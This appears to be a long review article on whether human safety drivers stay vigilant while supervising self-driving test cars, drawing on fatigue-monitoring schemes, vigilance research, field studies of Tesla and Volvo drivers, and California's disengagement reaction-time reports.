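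The remaining group, supplemental engagement, includes short tasks that keep the driver involved and a second alert after the car switches to manual control. A driver can cause this switch by accident, for instance by tapping the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. A driver who misses the first alert may not realise that nobody is driving. If the driver shows no sign of having taken over, the car gives the second alert, and if that fails, it can notify support staff.

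Favaro and colleagues recommend so many measures because no single one has proved effective enough. Extra measures help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a self-rating, a camera and a remote observer each miss 40% of cases of dangerous drowsiness. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss 6.4% of cases. But the camera and the observer both rely on the driver's face, so they may miss the same cases. If their misses overlap completely, the figure rises to 16%.

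### Watching the driver

A camera facing the driver tracks the eyelids, eyes and head. When the software detects fatigue or distraction, it alerts the driver, for example with a tone, a flashing light and a vibration in the seat. It can then send live video to several remote raters, who independently judge how drowsy the driver is. Raters also check on all drivers periodically to catch cases the software has missed. If a rater finds severe fatigue during one of these checks, a supervisor acts at once while other raters verify the finding.

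The raters cannot tell whether a video comes from an alarm or a routine check. If they knew that the software had already flagged a driver, they might be quicker to see drowsiness. They use a scale with five levels:

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Not drowsy | Fast, normal blinks and short glances around |
| Slightly drowsy | Slower blinks, longer glances, a less alert look |
| Moderately drowsy | Rubbing the face or eyes, restlessness, staring at a fixed point |
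| Very drowsy | Eyes closed for two seconds or longer, or rolling upwards or sideways |
| Extremely drowsy | Eyes closed for more than four seconds, with large body movements when dozing off or waking |

When the raters confirm severe fatigue, a supervisor contacts the specialist and may suggest a break, some exercise or a change of music. In serious cases, the company can send someone to retrieve the specialist and the car.

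The remote part of this system can prevent later lapses, but it is too slow to interrupt one in progress. In the earlier example of the stopped van, the driver had only 1.9 seconds to react, which is less than the two seconds of closed eyes that mark someone as very drowsy. By the time a rater had watched the video and a supervisor had called, the car would have hit the van or stopped. Only the alert inside the car could come soon enough to help, and the driver would still have to work out what was happening on the road.

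### Asking drivers how sleepy they are

Specialists fill in the sleepiness survey when they start or resume supervising the car. They rate how they felt over the previous five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a standard scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means extremely alert, 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, 6 means some signs of sleepiness, 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort, and 9 means fighting sleep.

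A score of 6 or more prompts the specialist to consider an extra break and then fill in the survey again. Six is the lowest score that describes any sleepiness, so a specialist who stops there stops before it becomes an effort to stay awake. Specialists may also take a break at a lower score. If the break doesn't help, the supervisor can offer support or give the specialist a task off the road.

Favaro and colleagues want employers to keep these scores out of performance reviews, because drivers who expected a high score to count against them would claim to be alert. The formal drowsiness ratings come from the cameras and raters instead. Keeping the scores out of reviews removes only part of the incentive to hide tiredness, because a high score still brings a supervisor's attention, and an employer may suspend a specialist whose fatigue keeps coming back. Trucking companies have a similar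 problem. NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report for Australia's truck regulator, lists working with drivers, rather than imposing monitoring on them, among the challenges.

Even an honest driver can misjudge how likely they are to fall asleep. Watling (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Reyner and Horne in which people drove a simulator after five hours' sleep. On 18% of the occasions when they rated themselves as very sleepy, they said they were unlikely to fall asleep but briefly did so shortly afterwards.

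A second crew member is a limited safeguard. Favaro and colleagues point out that this person sits beside the driver without a clear view of the driver's face, may be busy with other work and can become drowsy too. Waymo also found that specialists were reluctant to admit fatigue in front of a colleague or to report a tired colleague, and that they tended to assume all was well until the colleague spoke up.

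### Do the measures work?

Favaro and colleagues do not report rates of lapses or crashes with and without their measures. They cite more than ten years of road experience, but they acknowledge that most research on such measures concerns tasks other than supervising advanced automation, and that researchers still need to validate several of them for this job. The best available evidence therefore comes from tests of individual parts of the system, mostly on people who were driving the vehicle themselves.

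The raters' judgement is one weak point. Ahlstrom, Fors and colleagues (2015, *Video-based observer rated sleepiness versus self-reported subjective sleepiness in real road driving*) showed 40 untrained people one-minute clips of motorway drivers and asked them to rate each driver as alert, sleepy or very sleepy. Their answers matched the drivers' own ratings 41% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. When drivers had rated themselves very sleepy, the observers judged them alert 24% of the time. The observers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers matched the drivers'.

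Waymo's raters should do better than those in the 2015 test, who had to judge some poor-quality clips. The framework calls for Waymo's raters to be trained, pass a test on carefully checked videos and watch live feeds from two cameras. But sleepiness is hard to judge even from inside the car. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013) had observers in the back seat rate 24 drivers at different times of day. According to Ahlstrom and colleagues, ratings made in the car followed the general course of a driver's sleepiness but did not reliably pick up abrupt changes over five minutes. Remote raters also have to stay vigilant themselves, since they must look for occasional drowsiness in video of people who are mostly awake.

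Cameras make mistakes too. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, summarises tests by researchers at Monash University and two other institutions. On a test track, Subaru's factory-fitted system detected only about 10% of severe driving impairment events, such as near-crashes, and did not detect milder impairment. Its false alarm rate was 33%. A near-crash was 16 times more likely when the alarm sounded, so the 33% is probably the share of alarms that were false, not the share of uneventful periods in which the alarm went off.

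Guardian, a Seeing Machines system that recognises closing eyelids, seems to have done much better. NRMA calls it "highly effective" and reports that drivers were 27 times more likely to have a near-crash in the five minutes after it sounded an alarm. But this figure doesn't show how many near-crashes came without an alarm. Subaru's system missed about nine in ten severe events, even though its alarms were also a strong warning sign.

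Needless alerts annoy drivers, reduce their trust in the system and make them less likely to comply with later warnings, according to the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016). Even an accurate system will produce many false alarms if its drivers are usually alert. Suppose a driver is dangerously drowsy in 1% of ten-minute periods. A camera that catches 80% of those periods and wrongly flags 3% of the others will give nearly four false alarms for every correct one. Remote raters can spare the supervisor some needless calls, but by then the driver has already had the alert.

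Alarms appear to reduce fatigue among people who drive for work. NRMA reports a randomised trial in which fleet drivers had 55% fewer fatigue events and braked hard 48% less often with Guardian's alarms. Another system, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and its users chose to nap more often. Random assignment makes the Guardian trial much stronger evidence than a company's account of its own experience. Its hard-braking result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how the system detects fatigue. Still, the trial studied fleet drivers, so it doesn't show how many more software errors a safety driver would catch with the same alarms.

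These results are also better than those of older devices. In *Testing of Commercially Available Fatigue Monitors*, Haworth and Vulcan (1991) tried three products in the laboratory and found that the products sometimes detected fatigue but could not keep people alert.

An employer could also test alertness before a shift. In the Australian research, drivers who failed a three-minute reaction test on a tablet had about nine more lane deviations on their next drive. Unlike a self-rating, the test doesn't rely on drivers to judge their own sleepiness. But like a recruitment exam, it can't show how long a driver's attention will last.

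### Well-rested drivers who don't look

Preventing drowsiness may not be enough. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied the eight safety operators of a small fleet of self-driving buses in Linköping, Sweden, all professional bus drivers with four days of additional training. The operators rated their sleepiness before and after their shifts for two months in 2023. Only about 1% of the scores were 7 or higher, although the operators slept less than six hours on 27% of the recorded nights before a shift. The researchers regard this as a best case, because the employer had picked healthy, dedicated drivers, scheduled their work sensibly and let them take short breaks when needed.

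In an earlier part of the study, in 2021, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. For six locations on the route, the researchers decided in advance where an operator would need to look. When operators needed to look left, they failed to do so 21% of the time, compared with 38% for looking right and 58% for looking behind them. Their sleepiness scores were generally low but rose by about one point over an hour of driving. They divided their glances between directions in almost the same way in both hours, so a long shift doesn't seem to explain what they missed.

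Some of these omissions may have been harmless, because the operators could have seen some things in their peripheral vision and the buses travelled at only about 13 km/h. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have trusted the bus to monitor its surroundings, or may have been unable to stay attentive for so long. They also mention anecdotal reports that, outside the experiment, the buses ran red lights and drove over obstacles, which suggests that operators did not always step in when they should have.

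A rater looking for drowsiness would probably have found little wrong with these operators. To detect their lapses, an employer would have to compare where they looked with where they needed to look at each junction. The Linköping researchers did this by hand, coding recordings from six locations on one 3.7-kilometre route. A company whose test cars cover a whole city would need to automate the comparison with software that can identify what the driver should be looking at.

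## Do laboratory and simulator findings hold on real roads?

Most of the measured declines in vigilance come from experiments in which people watched a display. Those who think everyone's monitoring gets worse over time expect the same decline in test cars, since both jobs involve long waits for rare events. Others think safety drivers are different and doubt that results from students watching a screen apply to professionals watching a street. The disagreement also matters to supporters of redesigning the job, because cameras and extra breaks are worth their cost only if attention fails on shift.

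### A clock test, a simulator drive and a test shift

The table compares a test shift with Mackworth's clock test and with Greenlee's second simulator experiment.

| | Clock test | Simulator drive | Test shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per hour | 24 (each half-hour had 12, all within a 20-minute span) | About 48 or 96 | 10 to 20 takeovers on the first Oxfordshire route; 0.4 in a car that needs help once in 150 miles at 60 mph |
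| What counts as a signal | A pointer jumps 0.6 inches instead of 0.3 | A stopped vehicle juts 38 centimetres into the lane | Anything the car does wrong |
| Length | Up to two hours | 40 minutes | One to four hours at a time |
| Cost of a miss | None | None | Possible injury, penalty points or dismissal |
| Where to look | One dial | One or both sides of the road | All around the vehicle |
| Practice | A task invented for the experiment | Four minutes | Days to months of training, then experience with the car |

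Some of these differences favour the safety driver. A stopped van is much easier to see than a slightly longer jump of a pointer, and it stays in view for seconds rather than a fraction of a second. The driver can also look around, learn where the car tends to fail and take over before it reaches those places.

Other differences make the job harder. Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a signal looked like, but nobody can give a safety driver a complete list of the errors that new software might make. Mishler and Chen argue in *Boring but Demanding* that driving is easier than some vigilance tasks in this respect, because licensed drivers already know what to look out for. That is true of a car crossing the centre line, but less so of a software error, which the driver may recognise only by remembering how the car normally behaves.

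Errors on real roads can also be much rarer than signals in the laboratory. In a 1971 monograph, the traffic safety researcher Carl Stroh doubted that a task with more than 60 to 90 signals an hour was a true test of vigilance. Greenlee's busier groups faced signals at about that rate, while the Oxfordshire drivers faced far fewer errors an hour, even on their first route.

A 20% drop in the laboratory could therefore be smaller in a test car on the road because the signals are clearer, or larger because the driver waits so long for them.

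### Eighteen features of a vigilance task

Three researchers at Delft University of Technology made this kind of comparison systematically. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, took the most-cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s and listed the conditions that these works had in common. They arrived at 18 features. Four are the basic ingredients: a watcher, signals, harmless events and a task. The other fourteen describe them:

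- The watcher is alone.
- The signals are few, brief and hard to perceive, though clear to someone who is alerted to them, and the watcher can't predict when or where they will appear.
- The harmless events are frequent and look much like the signals.
- The task is long and monotonous, demands a response, gives no feedback on performance and requires the watcher to compare each event with a remembered standard.

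The researchers then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list of 18 features. They counted 39 as driving tasks, because both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving, such as braking for a pedestrian. The other 30 included tasks like pressing a button on hearing a tone. On average, the driving tasks clearly shared 36% of the features, compared with 64% for the others. No driving task shared more than 12. The researchers concluded that lessons from vigilance theory might not readily apply to driving.

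The 36% figure may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of task. The publications on driving tasks gave too little detail to judge another 46% of the features, and only 18% were clearly absent. Among the features that were reported, the driving tasks matched about two-thirds and the non-driving tasks about three-quarters. The publications stated a signal rate for just 8 of the 39 driving tasks, so the review is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of a large difference between driving and laboratory tasks.

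The evidence is stronger for one difference, comparison with memory, which was clearly absent from 20 of the driving tasks and clearly present in only one. In driving, a signal usually emerges from its surroundings, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. See's meta-analysis found the largest losses of sensitivity in fast tasks that relied on memory, so detection of ordinary hazards may decline less than detection of laboratory signals. This advantage doesn't extend to a safety driver who has to notice that the car is braking later than usual, because that requires comparison with memory.

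Automation may also make driving more like the classic vigilance task. Cabrall and colleagues estimated that responding to takeover requests could share 15 of that task's 18 features (about 83%) if the driver was alone and faced long inactive periods and false alarms. A safety driver working alone on a quiet road would meet many of these conditions, more than a driver in a busy city with an engineer in the next seat.

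### Does the laboratory create the decline?

Cabrall and colleagues trace doubts about laboratory vigilance research from the 1960s through critics such as Mackie and Wiener in the 1980s. The critics mainly worried that findings from artificial tasks might not apply to real work. In a laboratory task, participants must watch one display and can't do the things people normally do to stay alert, such as looking elsewhere, changing pace or stopping. Simulators also remove some of this freedom. In the Delft review, 74% of the simulated driving tasks required drivers to hold a set speed, a lane position or both, and only 48% included other traffic. Of the tasks on real roads, 91% included other traffic, and drivers were more often told simply to drive normally.

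Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) calls the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. Hancock argues that the experimenter creates the decrement by forcing someone to attend to something they would otherwise ignore. The observer then reduces their effort to suit the circumstances. Hancock regards this as a sensible adaptation rather than a loss of capacity, and he blames the decrement on whoever designed the work.

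Hancock's argument gives little reason to think that safety drivers are immune to lapses in vigilance. He accepts that detection falls when people have to monitor, and companies require safety drivers to monitor. His theory would support the case for professionals only if they experience the work as their own goal rather than an imposed one. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed sounded committed, but they also had supervisors, rules and fixed hours. Hancock concludes that designers should remove the need for enforced monitoring, which puts him closest to those who want to redesign the job.

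Researchers can test the critics' objections by making the laboratory task more like driving and checking whether the decline disappears. Mishler and Chen had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car and report oncoming vehicles that crossed the centre line, which any licensed driver would recognise as dangerous. The students still responded more slowly and detected fewer hazards as time passed, and their sensitivity fell. The study addresses the complaint that laboratory signals are meaningless, but the students could not take the wheel and had no crash to fear, so it does not address the complaint about consequences.

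Comparisons with manual driving in the same laboratory also help. If the artificial setting alone caused the decline, it should affect manual and automated driving equally. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by Greenlee in which people did the same 40-minute hazard task in a manual or an automated simulated car. Only those in the automated car became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. The laboratory setting alone is unlikely to explain that difference, though the experiment can't show how large the effect would be on a road.

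### Tesla drivers in the MIT study

The best-known evidence that consumer drivers stay vigilant comes from people using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study by Lex Fridman's team at MIT, used cameras fitted to cars to film the driver and the road. *MIT Study*, a summary by a reader called Rei on the news site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. Autopilot was in control for 34.8% of it, or about 112,500 miles.

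The MIT team examined 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. For each one, they judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. Rei, who gives a slightly lower total of 8,682, reports that drivers anticipated 90.6% of the situations and responded quickly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and there were no slow responses or missed detections. The MIT team concluded that these drivers' trust in Autopilot did not significantly weaken their supervision.

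The analysis started from disengagements. If a daydreaming driver didn't notice the car drifting over a lane line and the car then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse went uncounted. The study is good evidence that when drivers took over, they usually did so early enough, but it cannot give a hit rate because it left out the occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

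The team also measured something broader than vigilance in Mackworth's sense. Edward Niedermeyer's critical article in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, quotes the team's definition of "functional vigilance", which includes the driver's ability to decide when and where to let the automation drive. A consumer who sensibly uses Autopilot only on easy stretches of motorway scores well. A safety driver has less choice, because the company may want to test the software where it struggles.

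Niedermeyer mainly objects to the sample. The team recruited some Tesla owners through online enthusiast forums, and these owners might have driven carefully to make Autopilot look good. Other participants borrowed MIT's cars after the team had checked their driving and criminal records and given them more training than a buyer normally gets. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but this personal grievance doesn't weaken his objection. The screening and extra training make the borrowers a poor guide to ordinary Tesla owners but a somewhat better one to professional safety drivers.

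According to The Drive, the researchers acknowledged that Autopilot's faults may have kept users alert, because people who often see a system fail learn not to rely on it. The Oxfordshire bus drivers had a similar experience. If this explanation is right, the MIT result applies best to early prototypes and becomes less reassuring as the software improves.

### Volvo drivers over four weeks

Field trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and MIT suggest the opposite. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. In this paper, "disengagement" means handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel, not switching off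 the automation.

At first, the volunteers behaved much the same with and without automation. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show these signs of inattention with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Reagan, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), said they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. As the trial went on, inattention with adaptive cruise control alone was no higher than in manual driving, which suggests that automating the steering caused the increase.

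*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to three more samples, of 10, 10 and 9 drivers, who took part between 2016 and 2019. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group did these things often from the beginning. Across all its motorway driving, manual and automated, the third group spent 22.6% of the time on tasks that used the hands and eyes, such as holding a phone or eating, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% for the other groups.

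The third group's training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. The trial can't show whether the training caused the difference between the groups, because the third group also drove with newer software, drove different distances and had only nine members.

The trials show that consumer drivers give automation less attention once they are used to it. They don't show how many hazards the drivers missed, and the 12-fold increase may have been small in absolute terms. Drivers in the later trial had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time, so even a large relative increase could amount to a few seconds an hour. The drivers' behaviour also changed over weeks, whereas the performance of Mackworth's observers declined within half an hour. Safety drivers have supervisors and perhaps a camera to discourage phone use, but the growing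 trust that led to the Volvo drivers' behaviour could affect professionals too.

### Measuring attention in moving cars

Few experiments have tested within-drive decline on real roads. Two of the twenty papers in *Underload on the Road* used real roads, and one of those involved ten people driving for about 13 minutes.

In an experiment by Biondi and colleagues, 22 people drove for an hour with and without partial automation while responding to simple signals unrelated to traffic. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, report that performance on this detection task fell more steeply over time when the automation was on. This is probably the most direct evidence that the laboratory result holds on real roads, since the same people did both drives in real traffic. However, a driver who neglects an artificial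 signal may be giving more attention to the road, and the experiment didn't require anyone to catch a mistake by the car.

In a study by Morando and colleagues, also summarised by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with partial automation. To find out what drivers do with this spare attention, Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive past billboards in a simulator for ten minutes in each mode. With automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos later. The freedom to look around, which is supposed to protect real drivers from the boredom of laboratory tasks, can therefore also draw their attention to advertisements.

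Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) looked for changes in the brain instead. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 people listened for occasional high-pitched tones during six simulated drives of about five minutes each. About a third of a second after such a tone, the brain produces an electrical response called P3, which researchers treat as a sign of how much attention the tone received. P3 was smaller in the automated drives than in the manual ones. Because five minutes of monitoring is too short to tire anyone, the researchers suspect that automation lowers attention almost at once because it demands so little.

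Scanlon and colleagues used longer drives, with 28 participants spending an hour in each mode. Brain rhythms associated with fatigue and falling vigilance were stronger with automation and increased over time in both modes, as did the share of time participants' eyes were closed. Both experiments took place in simulators, so they cannot by themselves show that the same happens in traffic. But Reagan and colleagues cite controlled field studies that found differences in attentional demand between manual and automated driving, which depended on the drivers' experience with the automation.

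This evidence makes it unlikely that the decline occurs only in the laboratory, but it mostly concerns consumers using finished products on motorways. The closest evidence on professionals comes from the Linköping bus operators, whose scanning was incomplete but no worse at the end of a shift.

### Why a low crash count proves little

A crash during testing requires the car to make a dangerous error, the driver to miss it, and nothing else to prevent the collision. When dangerous errors are rare, the number of crashes provides almost no information about how often drivers miss them. This applies to the MIT dataset, which contained no crashes, and to a company that might defend its safety drivers by saying they have driven a great distance without a serious crash.

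Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 miles and its cars make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, or 10 in all. Suppose only one in five of the errors a driver misses leads to a crash, because the car often recovers or another road user gets out of the way. The table compares attentive drivers, who miss 5% of errors, with inattentive ones, who miss 30%.

| | Attentive drivers | Inattentive drivers |
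|---|---|---|
| Share of errors missed | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that one error causes a crash | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of no crashes in 100,000 miles | 90% | 54% |
| Chance of no crashes in 1,000,000 miles | 37% | 0.2% |

The inattentive drivers miss six times as many errors but still have a better than even chance of a clean record over 100,000 miles. A million miles would distinguish the two groups well, but only if the software stayed the same throughout, and in practice developers keep changing it.

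Near misses are more common than crashes and so provide more data, but someone has to notice them. If the company finds them by reviewing takeovers, it will have the same problem as the MIT study. Searching recordings of all the driving for errors, including those nobody responded to, would be better.

### Staging failures during real shifts

An employer could directly measure how often drivers catch the car's errors by having the car make errors at times that the researchers know but the driver doesn't. The car might begin to brake late for a stopped vehicle, while a separate, well-tested system would brake hard if the driver did nothing. A missed error would then cause an unpleasant stop. For errors too dangerous to stage in traffic, researchers could use a closed track at the end of an ordinary shift.

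The errors should occur at random times, some in the first 20 minutes and others after an hour or two. The car should also do some odd but harmless things, such as slowing early for a parked van, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as hits.

Staged errors have to stay rare, because people detect frequent signals better. One per shift might be enough. Researchers would need roughly 100 staged errors early in shifts and 100 late in shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75% in the share that drivers catch. Twenty drivers could encounter that many in ten shifts each. This calculation assumes that every error is independent, so researchers might need more if drivers differ greatly in ability.

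The test should include consumer drivers in the same car and on the same routes, with a professional ready to take over from them. If both groups' vigilance declined at the same rate, selection and training would not have protected the professionals from that decline, even if they caught more errors throughout. If only the consumer drivers' vigilance declined, that would be much stronger evidence for using professional drivers than interviews can provide. Researchers could also vary how long each stint lasts, since professionals who stay reliable for one hour may not stay reliable for four.

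Drivers would have to know that their employer sometimes stages errors, which might make them more attentive than usual. A company could deal with this by running the test permanently. Drivers would then be equally suspicious of the car every day, and the measured hit rate would reflect their normal performance.

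## How quickly test drivers take over

For a few years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how long their safety drivers took to resume control. Researchers who analysed the reports found averages of around one second, measured from when the car alerted the driver. That's fast for someone who may have had little to do for the past hour, and it could support the view that professionals are different from other drivers. But the figures don't show how long drivers took to notice errors without an alert.

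### What California's reports recorded

California's testing rules took effect in September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations. They required companies to report disengagements each year, including the driver's reaction time. The DMV defined this as the time from when the driver "was alerted of the technology failure" to when the driver "assumed manual control", according to *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018).

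The definition doesn't specify which action counts as assuming control. One company could have measured the time until the driver touched the brake, and another the time until the software switched itself off.

A larger problem is that the DMV's definition did not cover drivers noticing an error for themselves. Two log entries that Banerjee and colleagues reproduce show the difference. In November 2014, a Volkswagen issued a takeover request after a watchdog error, in which a timer found part of the computer unresponsive. The driver's response can be timed from that request. In May 2016, a Nissan Leaf failed to detect the vehicle in front of it, and the driver took over. The log mentions no alert, and the driver's response began with noticing the error.

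Companies reported both kinds of event as disengagements. In a 2017 draft of revised rules, the California DMV defined a disengagement as a switch to manual control either because the technology detected a failure or because the driver had to step in for safety. The draft still required companies to report reaction times, but the DMV removed that requirement from the final version. It also dropped a question about what type of incident the takeover had prevented. The revised rules took effect on April 1, 2018, so the takeover times come from the early years of testing, in cars that are now about a decade old.

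### The averages

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average. The spread of times was similar across companies, but times varied with the type of disengagement and road. Drivers were more likely to take control on their own initiative after experiencing automatic disengagements, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to a loss of trust.

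Banerjee and colleagues analysed reports covering September 2014 to November 2016, in which 12 companies recorded 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1.1 million miles of automated driving. The test drivers' mean reaction time was 0.85 seconds. For comparison, they cite an earlier study in which people driving test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to brake, and about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars. They conclude that supervising a self-driving car requires as much alertness as driving an ordinary one.

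A 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues found larger differences between companies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with mean takeover times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, so most of the takeovers must have come from the faster companies. The spread is hard to reconcile with the stable times that Dixit and colleagues found. The slower companies may have had slower drivers, given them less urgent warnings, or counted the takeover as complete at a later point.

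Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, compared the reaction times that companies reported from 2015 to 2017 with published braking tests of car drivers and motorcyclists. The comparison is reasonable for a driver who hears an alarm, because a braking test also begins with an obvious signal. It is much less useful for a driver who has to work out, without an alarm, that the car is about to make a mistake.

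A fast response to an alarm doesn't show that the driver was paying attention beforehand. A loud tone can make a distracted driver alert again, much as Mackworth's telephone message did for his observers. The California averages are therefore better evidence that safety drivers were ready to use the controls than that they were watching the road.

### Slower takeovers as the miles add up

Dixit and Banerjee both found that reaction times rose as companies drove more automated miles. Dixit and colleagues think drivers came to trust the cars more, while Banerjee and colleagues think drivers became less alert as the technology improved. Either explanation would worry an employer and would fit the view that monitoring gets worse when errors become rare.

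The relationship is weak, however. Banerjee and colleagues report a correlation between miles and reaction time of 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

- Waymo: 0.19² = 0.036, or about 4%
- Mercedes-Benz: 0.11² = 0.012, or about 1%

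Over 95% of the variation in reaction times therefore had to do with other things, such as the kind of failure, the road, the driver or mistakes in the records. Both correlations are statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.007), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but with hundreds of takeovers even a very small effect can be significant.

If Waymo's reaction times had a standard deviation of half a second, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that takeovers were, on average, about a tenth of a second slower for each additional standard deviation in miles. A car at 40 mph travels less than two metres in that time.

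Even this small increase may have causes other than a loss of attention. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that companies fixed the easiest faults first, and the faults that remained may have taken drivers longer to deal with. A company might also have made its warnings come earlier, which would let drivers take longer to respond.

The correlation also doesn't measure the vigilance decrement within a shift, because the miles built up over months. Researchers would need to know how long each driver had been supervising the car when the alert came to test for that decline. They would need to follow individual drivers to study the effect of practice.

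### Problems with the data

The mean of 0.85 seconds includes some much slower takeovers. The times that Banerjee and colleagues plot extend to about 4 seconds for Waymo and about 20 for Mercedes-Benz. If 95 takeovers took 0.6 seconds each and another 5 took 5.6 seconds each, the mean would still be 0.85 seconds, but in one takeover out of twenty, a car going 40 mph would travel 100 metres before the driver had control. Someone assessing safety would therefore want to know how many takeovers took longer than two or three seconds, as well as the mean.

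Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours. Banerjee and colleagues suspect a measurement error but could not confirm it. They must have left the entry out of their mean, because it would have added about 2.7 seconds even if all 5,328 disengagements had a recorded time. Leaving it out was sensible, but the entry shows that companies could submit an absurd figure without anyone correcting it. Less obvious errors, such as 8 seconds in place of 0.8, would be much harder to spot.

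Some companies reported a range rather than a single reaction time, and Banerjee and colleagues used the upper end. An entry of "less than one second" would count as one second, even if the driver took only half a second. This makes drivers look slower than they were. It also hides differences between takeovers, because if a company always reported the same range, its drivers would always appear to react at the same speed.

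The companies timed their own drivers and chose their own reporting formats. Only some gave reaction times, and Banerjee and colleagues had to extract the figures from scanned documents, partly by hand. Their chart of these times covers six companies, whose cars differed enormously in how often they disengaged. The table combines their counts of disengagements and miles with the share of disengagements that drivers started themselves.

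| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Started by the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,360 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Tesla | 182 | 3 | 2% |
| Delphi | 572 | 35 | Not given |
| Nissan | 135 | 41 | 46% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 57 | 0% |
| Waymo | 464 | 2,285 | 50% |

Waymo drove more than 90% of all the miles but accounts for about 16% of these disengagements. Mercedes-Benz drove about 2,400 miles and accounts for 46%. If every disengagement had a recorded time, almost half of the times in the average would come from drivers whose car handed over control, or needed correcting, about every two miles. Drivers who had to take over that often had good reason to be ready. A Waymo driver averaging 30 mph would have gone about 76 hours between disengagements, which is much closer to the conditions in which vigilance is supposed to fail.

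Waymo's takeover times nevertheless had the shorter tail. If rare disengagements alone made drivers slow, Waymo's times should have had the longer tail. This suggests that well-run professional supervision helps, but the evidence is weak because the two companies may have timed different things and their cars may have failed in different ways.

As the last column of the table shows, drivers started about half of the disengagements at Waymo and Mercedes-Benz, and nearly half at Nissan. Banerjee and colleagues describe these as precautionary, for instance when a driver felt uncomfortable or wanted to prevent an accident. Such takeovers need not follow an alert, so a company could leave the time blank, enter zero or measure something else, such as how long the driver took to switch off the automation after deciding to. The times are therefore more meaningful when the car detected its own failure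 than when the takeover depended on the driver's vigilance.

### Why simulator drivers look slower

Drivers in experiments usually take longer to take over than test drivers do. According to Liang and colleagues, the 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. That average is about three times the mean Banerjee and colleagues found for test drivers. Liang and colleagues see the contrast with Favarò's figures as a sign that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

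The contrast could also mean that professionals take over faster than ordinary drivers, but neither conclusion is reliable because the two sets of figures differ in more than the setting and the drivers.

Most takeover research concerns Level 3 cars, which don't require constant watching, so participants are often doing something else when the request comes. A safety driver, by contrast, is supposed to be watching the road already. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who were reading took an average of 3.61 seconds, and older ones took 4.33 seconds.

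Distraction doesn't explain the whole gap. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers with no other task averaged 2.4 to 3.5 seconds, depending on their age and the traffic. Talking on the phone changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds, while going from light to heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1 second. Heavy traffic gives a driver more to check before acting. Safety drivers in cities would face the same difficulty, so one might expect them to take longer than 0.85 seconds.

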